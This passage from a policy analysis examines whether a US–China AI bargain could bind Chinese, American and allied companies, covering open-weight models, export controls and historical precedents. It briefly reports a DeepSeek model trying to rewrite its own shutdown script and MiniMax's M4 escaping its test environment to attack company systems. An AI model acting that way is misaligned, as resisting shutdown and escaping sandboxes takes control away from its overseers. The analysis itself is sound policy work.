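But Chinese companies have also broken one of China's international promises against Beijing's apparent wishes. China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, by 2010. Global emissions of the gas began rising again in about 2013, and in 2019 scientists used air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Factories there had apparently kept using it to make insulating foam because it was cheap. The government raided factories and tightened its inspections, and emissions fell back. Putnam would call this involuntary defection. It ended after outsiders detected it by sampling the air, a method that can't detect an AI training run.

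Dodge and Hochberg's two claims about Beijing's motives are also in some tension. Suppose a cap on training held back the American labs while Chinese labs, with far less compute, still had room to grow. China would then gain by complying, and would be tempted to cheat only later, when its own labs reached the limit. After *Medellín*, American compliance is also less automatic than they suggest.

Beijing also has its own reasons to want control. Two of Reuters' sources said in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, because it could exploit flaws in software and because Washington might use it against China. The authorities have begun to worry about Chinese models too. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes a government that wants to spread its open models as widely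 as possible but fears what the more advanced ones could do. In explaining the October draft, the commerce ministry warned that AI that writes malicious code could endanger China and everyone else if "non-state actors" obtained it. It said the controls would help keep AI under human control, the same aim Xi stated in Shenzhen a month later.

That is a good reason for Beijing to enforce a rule against the spread of hacking tools, and Washington shares it, but it is a poor reason to enforce a cap on training. If anything, fear of Mythos encourages China to train more capable models. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called for China to develop its own Mythos.

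Chinese analysts suspect American labs much as Dodge and Hochberg suspect Chinese ones. According to The Cairo Review, they see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a lab's principles. The article finds no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with their country's military. The analysts overlook that Anthropic sued the US government and won one of its two cases. Even so, Beijing might well treat a breach by an American lab as Trump's doing.

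Washington would make the same assumption about a breach by a Chinese lab, and with better reason, because the more power a government has over its companies, the harder it is to believe that one of them acted alone. Xi's strong control over Chinese firms would help him keep an agreement, but it would also make a breach he didn't intend look deliberate.

The two governments already have a similar dispute. American officials accuse Chinese companies of "distillation", which here means training a model on an American model's answers to copy its abilities, and have talked of sanctions. The Chinese commerce ministry replied on its English-language site that Washington was stigmatising Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds". No US–China agreement forbids distillation, so this isn't cheating in Dodge and Hochberg's sense. But if the ministry responded the same way to a suspected treaty breach,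 the two sides would have trouble even establishing what had happened.

### What Xi could deliver and what he could prove

Whether Beijing could bind Chinese companies, would want to, and could convince Washington that it had depends on the rule. The judgements in this table are rough, and those about what Beijing would want could change with the release of the next American AI model.

| Rule | Could Beijing bind its companies? | Would it want to? | Could Washington tell? |
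|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on training runs | Probably, with a new rule | Perhaps, until Chinese labs reach the cap | Only with access to data centres or their records |
| Testing before release | Yes, by adding tests to the filing process | Probably, for hacking and similar dangers | Only if Beijing shared the results |
| A ban on publishing dangerous weights | Mostly, by refusing export licences | Doubtful, because open models win foreign users | Yes, once a model is public |
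| Limits on military use | Yes, by ordering the armed forces | Unclear | Hardly at all |

Beijing has most reason to resist a ban on publishing certain model weights, but this is also the rule Washington could check most easily. If a Chinese company published banned weights, American researchers could download them the same day, so nobody would need to argue about whether it had broken the rule.

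A cap on training would be much harder to check, partly because Chinese developers may get some of their compute from chips that US export controls forbid them to have. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also mention that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing Nvidia chips. A Chinese lab that honestly declared its computing power could be giving Washington the evidence for sanctions against it. Negotiators might have to promise an amnesty for declared chips, which many members of Congress would hate.

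Dodge and Hochberg think that proof is close to impossible in any case. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) Their argument is a strong objection to limits on how people use a model. It is less convincing when they extend it to computing power, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could examine both if Beijing let them in. But after the reports about Mythos and the NSA, Chinese officials may not want Americans near the country's best data centres.

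## Could a bargain reach open-weight models?

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, customers could use it only on the company's servers. Moonshot uploaded the weights eleven days later, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Until then, Beijing could have stopped the release by telling one company to wait. British and American officials tested the model's hacking abilities during those eleven days and published their results, but they had no power to make Moonshot withhold the weights. After the upload, stopping the model's spread would have meant finding everybody who had a copy.

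An agreement could target developers that have not yet published their weights, weights already in circulation, or the people who run and retrain them. Only the developers are easy to bind, because about ten of them are near the frontier, both governments know where they are, and a company that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model.

Weights in circulation are much harder to control. Cheung and Wang point out that once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 variants on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A government could order Hugging Face to take a model down, but copies people had already downloaded would remain.

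The developer's safeguards may not last either. Some are filters that run on its own servers and don't come with the download. Others are trained into the model, and users can remove them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them.

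Using an open-weight model for hacking is already a crime in both the US and China, but the police have to find the user, who may live in neither country.

Officials have good reason to delay doubtful releases of open-weight models, because they can't recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, but can still approve a harmless one after holding it back for two months.

### What still limits a user?

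The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. MiniMax's new M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly a million dollars. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use the models on a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones.

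That is more reassuring about large campaigns than about a single attack, because an attacker can rent the chips. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, 35 cost about $100 an hour. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, cost about $1,000 each. Smaller models are also improving. In early December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose 35 billion parameters would fit on one H100.

Renting compute at least involves a cloud provider, which can check who its customers are. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, considers cloud services, identity checks and monitoring more promising in the long run than denying rivals chips. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so rules for cloud providers could cover a large share of it. But providers do not normally inspect which model a customer is running, and few customers would want them to.

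Hosting sites can slow casual users, though anyone with the files can post them somewhere else. American chips are also becoming less useful for control. MiniMax reports that M4 makes full use of chips from Huawei and from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that matching one Nvidia chip takes four of Huawei's and that production is still limited. So American chip controls still make running a model in China more expensive, but can't prevent it.

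### What can American export controls reach?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". The table gives a rough assessment of the main candidate chokepoints.

| Point of control | What US export controls can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
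| An American developer, before publication | Require a licence, as the June letter to Anthropic did | Disputed legal authority, and a free-speech challenge |
| A Chinese developer, before publication | Restrict its supply of American chips and technology | It can publish anyway |
| Published weights | Almost nothing | The rules generally exempt published technology |
| Hosting sites | Little without a new rule | Copies can move to sites abroad |
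| Cloud providers | Limit some services to foreign customers | Doubtful authority over remote use, and no effect on Americans |
| Chips | Require a licence for export | Smuggling, and Chinese alternatives |

Even the Biden administration's most ambitious export rule, announced in January 2025, exempted models whose weights were already public. The rule would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese legal scholars have noticed that uploading a model to Hugging Face counts as publishing it under American law.

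The US government can punish a Chinese developer and still fail to stop it from releasing models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to provide the company with American technology. Z.ai has since published several stronger models, including GLM-5.3.

American officials have considered going further. According to Lawfare, Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", and one proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press describes the threatened controls as retaliation for distillation, which suggests Washington might trade them away. Perhaps Trump could drop the threat of sanctions if Xi agreed to hold back models with dangerous abilities.

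Washington has a reason to want that trade, because Chinese releases make its own controls harder to maintain. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that June's restrictions on Anthropic collapsed partly because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. American labs would make the same point against any limit that applied only to them.

### American companies that run Chinese models

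Some American businesses would also suffer if Chinese releases stopped. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Airbnb told them that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one model might take six months.

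Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. This kind of use does not appear in trade figures, so governments that agreed to regulate every user would first have to identify them.

The full report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that Chinese models are popular because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that American developers offer no competitive alternative. It describes their release as a strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. It also warns that the models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss.

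In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the chairs compare this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment. A House committee warned against the equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairs expect removing Chinese AI to be just as slow and expensive.

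The comparison is only partly fair. Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. Samm Sacks, a China technology expert, argues in Semafor that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server. But Airbnb does depend on Alibaba for the next version of Qwen.

One of the chairs' main recommendations is to build American open-weight models that could replace the Chinese ones. That would be hard to reconcile with an agreement, because Washington would be encouraging its own companies to publish better weights while asking Beijing to restrain Chinese companies. The two aims are compatible only if the agreement covers specific dangers, such as hacking ability, and leaves ordinary business models alone.

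### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

An American ban on publication would also face a constitutional objection that dates from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech under the First Amendment.

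A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that the licensing scheme was a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Later that year another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said national security could sometimes justify restrictions.

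It is uncertain whether the same reasoning covers weights. Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, and the Bernstein panel relied heavily on that. Weights are numbers produced by training, and although researchers study them, nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. A later case also favours the government. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

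Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Judging from the Bernstein case, those should include published criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a court. A review with a 30-day limit and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than the June letter to Anthropic.

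A treaty with China would not overcome the objection, because an international agreement can't authorise what the Constitution forbids. Aiming the ban at foreign models would not help much either. The First Amendment does not protect Moonshot in Beijing, but Americans have some right to receive what foreigners publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad, including a copy of the *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it. An American who wanted to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 could cite that case to challenge a ban.

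### Why has Beijing allowed open releases?

Beijing has no comparable legal problem, so Chinese companies release open models because it allows them to. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy concludes that officials did not consider the open release of Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks they believe open models improve China's reputation, bring customers to its cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. He thinks they also see open release as a way to make up for the start-ups' shortage of chips, since a company that can't serve every user can let others run its model.

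Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a published model. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run such a model on closed networks, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely enough to trace anyone who tried to mobilise people with a model. He thinks hacking is more likely to change it, but notes that China was already very vulnerable to American hackers and that an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model.

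In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how much help Kimi K3 might give such an attacker. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

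The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

Those results probably made it easier for Beijing to tolerate Kimi K3, but they look dated since GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open models become nearly as risky as Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as Washington did, that they are too dangerous to release.

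A biological scare might also change Beijing's mind. Webster imagines a laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen. Even then, he says, officials might prefer measures other than a ban on publication, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

Webster's last explanation is that China benefits from being slightly behind. If advanced AI causes some new kind of disaster, American labs will probably encounter it first, and Beijing will have a few months to block similar Chinese releases.

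### DeepSeek and MiniMax become more careful

Some Chinese developers have begun to limit their own open releases. DeepSeek used to state that it publicly released all its model weights. On 3 December it published a 12-page risk policy that requires separate approval for online services and for downloads, so a model approved as an online service may still be refused release as a download. Before any open release, the company will test the model without the filters it uses on its servers.

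The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones.

| Tier | How capable the model is in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
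| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of the danger, extra safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | Committee approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, law and product, and can invite outside experts. Liu wonders whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with their business interests. Outsiders may not be able to tell, because DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analyses.

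A more serious problem is that a model's tier depends on what competitors have published. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight rival, so it needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard procedures, although it is as dangerous as before. This makes sense for one company, whose restraint would achieve little once an equally capable model was available. But if every developer adopted the same policy, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them, so an agreement between governments would need fixed thresholds.

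MiniMax, by contrast, restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In MiniMax's tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also combined software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, so MiniMax strengthened its defences.

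It is less clear how well the restriction would hold once the model's weights are published. If MiniMax blocks the abilities with a filter on its servers, anyone who downloads the model could run it without the filter. Removing the abilities from the weights would probably last longer, though users might be able to train some of them back in.

### If the frontier stood still

Suppose Trump and Xi agreed to halt the development of more capable closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not train anything more capable than they have today, but open-weight developers could keep publishing models.

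Without a freeze, the best open-weight developers would match today's closed models in about three months. If they can keep up their pace without help from the closed labs, a freeze wouldn't delay this or their later progress. For example, an ability that the closed labs would have reached in six months and the open-weight developers in nine would still become public in nine months, but no closed lab would have had it first.

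A freeze that left out open-weight developers could make things worse for defenders. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it restricted the model to organisations it trusted so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Under such a freeze, defenders would lose this head start, because attackers would get the next such model on the same day as everyone else.

The freeze works better if followers depend on the leaders. Let L be their lag in months before the freeze, and d the share of their progress that comes from studying the leaders' models and research. Assume that this help shrinks as the gap does, because there is less left to learn. When the gap is g, followers close it at a rate of

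(1 − d) + d(g/L)

months of progress per month, and they reach the frozen frontier after

T = (L/d) × ln(1/(1 − d))

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the leaders also withdrew their models and stopped publishing research, the followers would immediately lose all of this help, and the time would be L/(1 − d). With a three-month lag, the results are:

| Share of followers' progress that depends on leaders | Today's best abilities become public, leaders' models still on sale | The same, if followers lose all access | Abilities six months beyond today's become public, leaders' models still on sale |
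|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| Four fifths | 6 months | 15 months | 36 months |

Even if followers depend heavily on copying closed models, the freeze would only double the time they need to match abilities those models already have, as long as they can still use them. For hacking, where some tests find a six-month lag, that time would rise to about twelve months. The freeze would delay abilities that no model has yet much longer, because followers would have nobody to copy once they had caught up.

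The true share is hard to estimate. The House chairs find that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) adds that American firms sell training data to Chinese labs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. That would make sense if the American models on sale refused to help with attacks, since their answers would then contain little to copy. But MiniMax designed much of M4's architecture itself, and it could hardly have copied attacks on encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken.

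These figures depend on the fastest follower willing to publish its weights, so persuading most such developers to stop would not help much. A freeze meant to keep dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months would have to cover publication as well as training.

Beijing might come to want that too. If the American labs stopped advancing, Chinese developers would be the first to encounter any new danger, and Chinese officials would lose the few months of warning that have made open releases seem safe.

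## Could it reach companies in allied and other countries?

Developers in the United States and China depend on companies that answer to neither government. Some foreign companies supply equipment or chips, some train their own models, and others host data centres used for training. Each kind would cause different problems for an agreement.

| Foreign companies | Examples | Could they spoil a bargain today? | Who has authority over them? |
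|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | ASML (Netherlands), TSMC (Taiwan), SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Only slowly, by equipping a country outside it | Their own governments; Washington, if they use American technology |
| Developers | Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada) | Not a cap on training; perhaps later a ban on publishing dangerous weights | Their own governments; the European Commission for models sold in the EU |
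| Hosts | G42 (United Arab Emirates), Humain (Saudi Arabia), data centres in Malaysia | Yes, if a cap ignored training done abroad | The host government; Washington, through chip licences |

ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses them to make nearly all the best AI processors, including Nvidia's, and the two Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processors. These suppliers can't train a frontier model with what they make, but they could equip someone who would. A new chip factory takes years to build, so negotiators would have time to respond.

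Mistral is too small to break a cap set near the largest American training runs. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris. In raw speed, these equal about 35,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. Cohere's new Canadian data centre belongs to an American company, CoreWeave. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand safety evaluations of the most powerful models and order a model off the European market. But the Commission would have little reason to use these powers to enforce a limit that Trump and Xi had set without it.

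The Gulf hosts have more chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, which would give each about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute. Far larger sites are planned, partly for American labs.

### How an American rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

If a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and pays TSMC to make it in Taiwan, the chip can need an American licence even though no American is a party to the sale. TSMC's factory uses American machines, and the "foreign direct product rule" covers some chips made with them, depending on the chip and the buyer. If TSMC shipped the chip without a required licence, Washington could fine TSMC or cut off its supply of American machines, software and spare parts.

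This is hard to avoid, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology controls in Biden's White House. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that five companies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), and the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. He thinks nobody could design American technology out of the supply chain.

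The first Trump administration used the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied the same idea to all of China, requiring licences for certain advanced chips going to any buyer there. It added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, which brought the Korean companies under the controls.

Washington has also asked allied governments to write rules of their own. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted some less advanced equipment. Washington widened its own equipment rule in 2024 but exempted both countries. ASML is presumably less likely to evade a Dutch law than an American one, and the Dutch government doesn't have to justify letting a foreign government regulate the country's largest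 technology company.

American officials wrote these rules to hold China back. A US–China agreement would have to apply them to other countries, for instance by refusing chips to a developer that planned a training run above the agreed cap. That might work well against a newcomer, but it would do much less about a company like Mistral that already had its chips, and nothing about a model whose weights were already public.

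### Smuggled chips and rented ones

In 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied matching chips to Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, had strong reason to obey the rule but had not known where its chips were going.

Smugglers have also moved finished chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, that would buy about 50,000 chips. The prosecutors say the men set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

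A Chinese lab may not need to smuggle chips if it can rent access to them. In 2025 the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which a Shanghai start-up had arranged to use. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and the deal appears to have been legal. McGuire pointed out earlier in 2026 that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without breaking American law. Biden's officials restricted this kind of renting just before they left office, but the Trump administration withdrew the restrictions and had not replaced them when McGuire spoke.

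One advantage of rented chips for Washington is that an American cloud company can switch them off. But McGuire's host, Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that the provider would always know when to, since a Chinese lab can rent through a front company.

An agreement that caps training would have to specify whose limit applies when a lab trains abroad. The simplest rule is to count the training run toward the limit of the developer's home country. If ByteDance trained a model in Malaysia, the run would count toward China's limit, even though Malaysia has authority over the data center and the United States licensed the chips. Each of the three governments might then leave it to the others to check the run.

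The American hold on chips should last for some years. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to 17 times within two years. AI Frontiers is less confident. It argues that export controls mainly delay competitors, because they also give them an incentive to find substitutes. The two views are compatible, but a treaty might need to last longer than the controls remain effective.

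### The Siberian pipeline

Washington's most serious failure to bind allied companies came in 1982. The Soviet Union was using European equipment and credit to build a 3,000-mile pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to buyers in Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on the gas and that Moscow would spend the proceeds on Western technology.

When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting $175 million worth of rotors and other parts for the pipeline's compressors. British, West German and Italian companies needed those parts to complete their own orders. Only one other company, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, could make the rotors, under a General Electric licence, according to the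 Congressional Research Service (1982).

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. Hardt and Gold (1982) explain in *Soviet Gas Pipeline* that the extension was meant to stop Alsthom from replacing the missing rotors. It applied even to contracts already signed.

*Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019) recounts that European companies began to comply. They had sales in the United States to protect. Their governments, however, refused. On 22 July, France ordered its companies to honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, told the House of Commons it was wrong that "one very powerful nation" could prevent companies from fulfilling existing contracts. In early August, her trade secretary used a 1980 law to order four companies to carry on. One of them,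 John Brown, built turbines at Clydebank. A peer reminded the House of Lords that unemployment there was close to 20 per cent (Hansard, 1982).

The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, was in the worst position. It had finished three of the 21 compressors it owed the Soviet Union when its parent told it to stop work. The French government then used a 1959 law to requisition its services. The subsidiary's managers could not obey both governments, and because they worked in France, they obeyed the French one. The three compressors left Le Havre on a French freighter, and the US government barred Dresser France from receiving any American goods, services or technology.

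The European Community (1982) protested that the ban was illegal because goods and technology "do not have any nationality". Its lawyers added that American law itself forbade American companies from joining other countries' boycotts.

The Europeans also thought Reagan was protecting American business. He refused to stop selling grain to the Soviet Union. In 1981 he had persuaded Japan to hold back Komatsu's sale of pipe-laying machines. Ten days after the Japanese prime minister agreed, the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival, Caterpillar, to sell similar ones.

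More turbines left Glasgow, and Italian and West German companies shipped equipment too. Washington penalised the companies, but soon limited the penalties to oil and gas technology because broader ones were hurting American firms. On 13 November Reagan dropped the sanctions. European companies signed another $1.5 billion of contracts with the Soviet Union within six months.

Reagan's officials correctly predicted that companies would give way, but they wrongly thought this would settle the matter. In a US–China bargain, Washington could similarly control ASML only if the Dutch government didn't order the company to ignore Washington. The Dutch could also complain, as Europeans did over American grain sales to the Soviet Union, that the US restricts its allies' trade while allowing its own. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, where ASML makes roughly a third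 of its machine sales but still can't sell its best machines.

The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union could finish the pipeline with smaller turbines of its own, whereas nobody has a substitute for ASML's best machines. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, so they would find it harder to defy Washington than France did. But an ally that can't openly refuse may still enforce the rule half-heartedly.

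### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quieter submarines

In the next case, companies in allied countries broke a rule their governments had accepted. Since 1949, Western countries had coordinated restrictions on exports to the communist world through a committee in Paris known as COCOM. The committee was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the common lists of restricted goods under its own law. The lists barred companies from selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could cut along three or more axes at once.

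King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB got hold of much better machines. It approached a small Japanese trading company, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a ship's propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines.

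Both companies applied for export approval and lied on the forms. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler, two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for that simpler model. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard. Toshiba Machine sold four more in 1983, disguised as drilling machines. Lawyers whom Toshiba hired to investigate found that "the highest level" of Toshiba Machine had approved the sale, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

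American officials believed that the machines helped the Soviet navy make its submarines much quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. By one account, the sale came to light because an employee of the small trading company tried to blackmail the others and then wrote to COCOM. By another, the Pentagon noticed the quieter submarines first.

Norway admitted the violation in early 1987, and Japan did so by July after months of delay, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it more than $100 million in sales, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. In March 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba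 Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000.

A fine of that size would not deter anyone from a $17 million contract. An American government paper in the CIA's files (1987) says that Japan and Norway recognised that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened their laws. Congress also imposed sanctions on both companies. But Norwegian police found that several other European companies had been diverting technology to the Soviet Union since the 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*.

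An AI agreement that allied governments supported could fail in the same way if their officials relied on what companies told them. A data centre operator could describe a frontier training run as ordinary commercial work, much as Toshiba Machine described nine-axis machines as two-axis ones. State ownership would not necessarily prevent this, since the Norwegian state owned Kongsberg. A scandal eventually pushed Japan and Norway to change their laws, but it came about six years after the first sale, a long delay given how quickly AI develops.

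### How Washington and Moscow stopped others from building the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, is a better precedent for a bargain between two governments. It recognised five nuclear powers and required its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together during the Cold War, then pressed other countries to join.

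The Soviet Union and the United States had not always wanted to keep nuclear weapons from their allies. In the 1950s Moscow helped China's nuclear programme, and Washington later planned a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries. Soviet leaders feared that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to a bomb of its own. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments reached an understanding about NATO between 1964 and 1966. Washington gave up the fleet but kept American bombs in Europe under its own control.

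Scholars disagree over whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or a "grand bargain" that most countries accepted freely. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that it had to be both. Most countries would rather have no bomb than live among neighbours who all had one, so they complied voluntarily. A few wanted a bomb anyway and had to be coerced, which the superpowers could manage only because there were few such countries.

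Coercing an ally also required the superpowers to cooperate. If Washington threatened an ally over its nuclear programme and Moscow offered that ally protection, Washington would lose the ally without stopping the programme. So each superpower had to trust the other not to exploit its disputes with allies. According to a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments worked it out in private, sometimes hid it, and acted against other countries' interests.

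According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, the Soviet Union told the United States in August 1977 that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, even though the warning risked exposing a Soviet spy. The United States confirmed the report and, with its allies, pressed South Africa to stop the preparations. South Africa did so, but later built six bombs in secret. The United States pressed some of its friends at least as hard. In the 1970s it made South Korea give up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and it forced Taiwan to cut back its nuclear research. Bell and colleagues (2023) list alliances, sanctions and help with civilian nuclear power among the tools that the United States used on both allies and adversaries.

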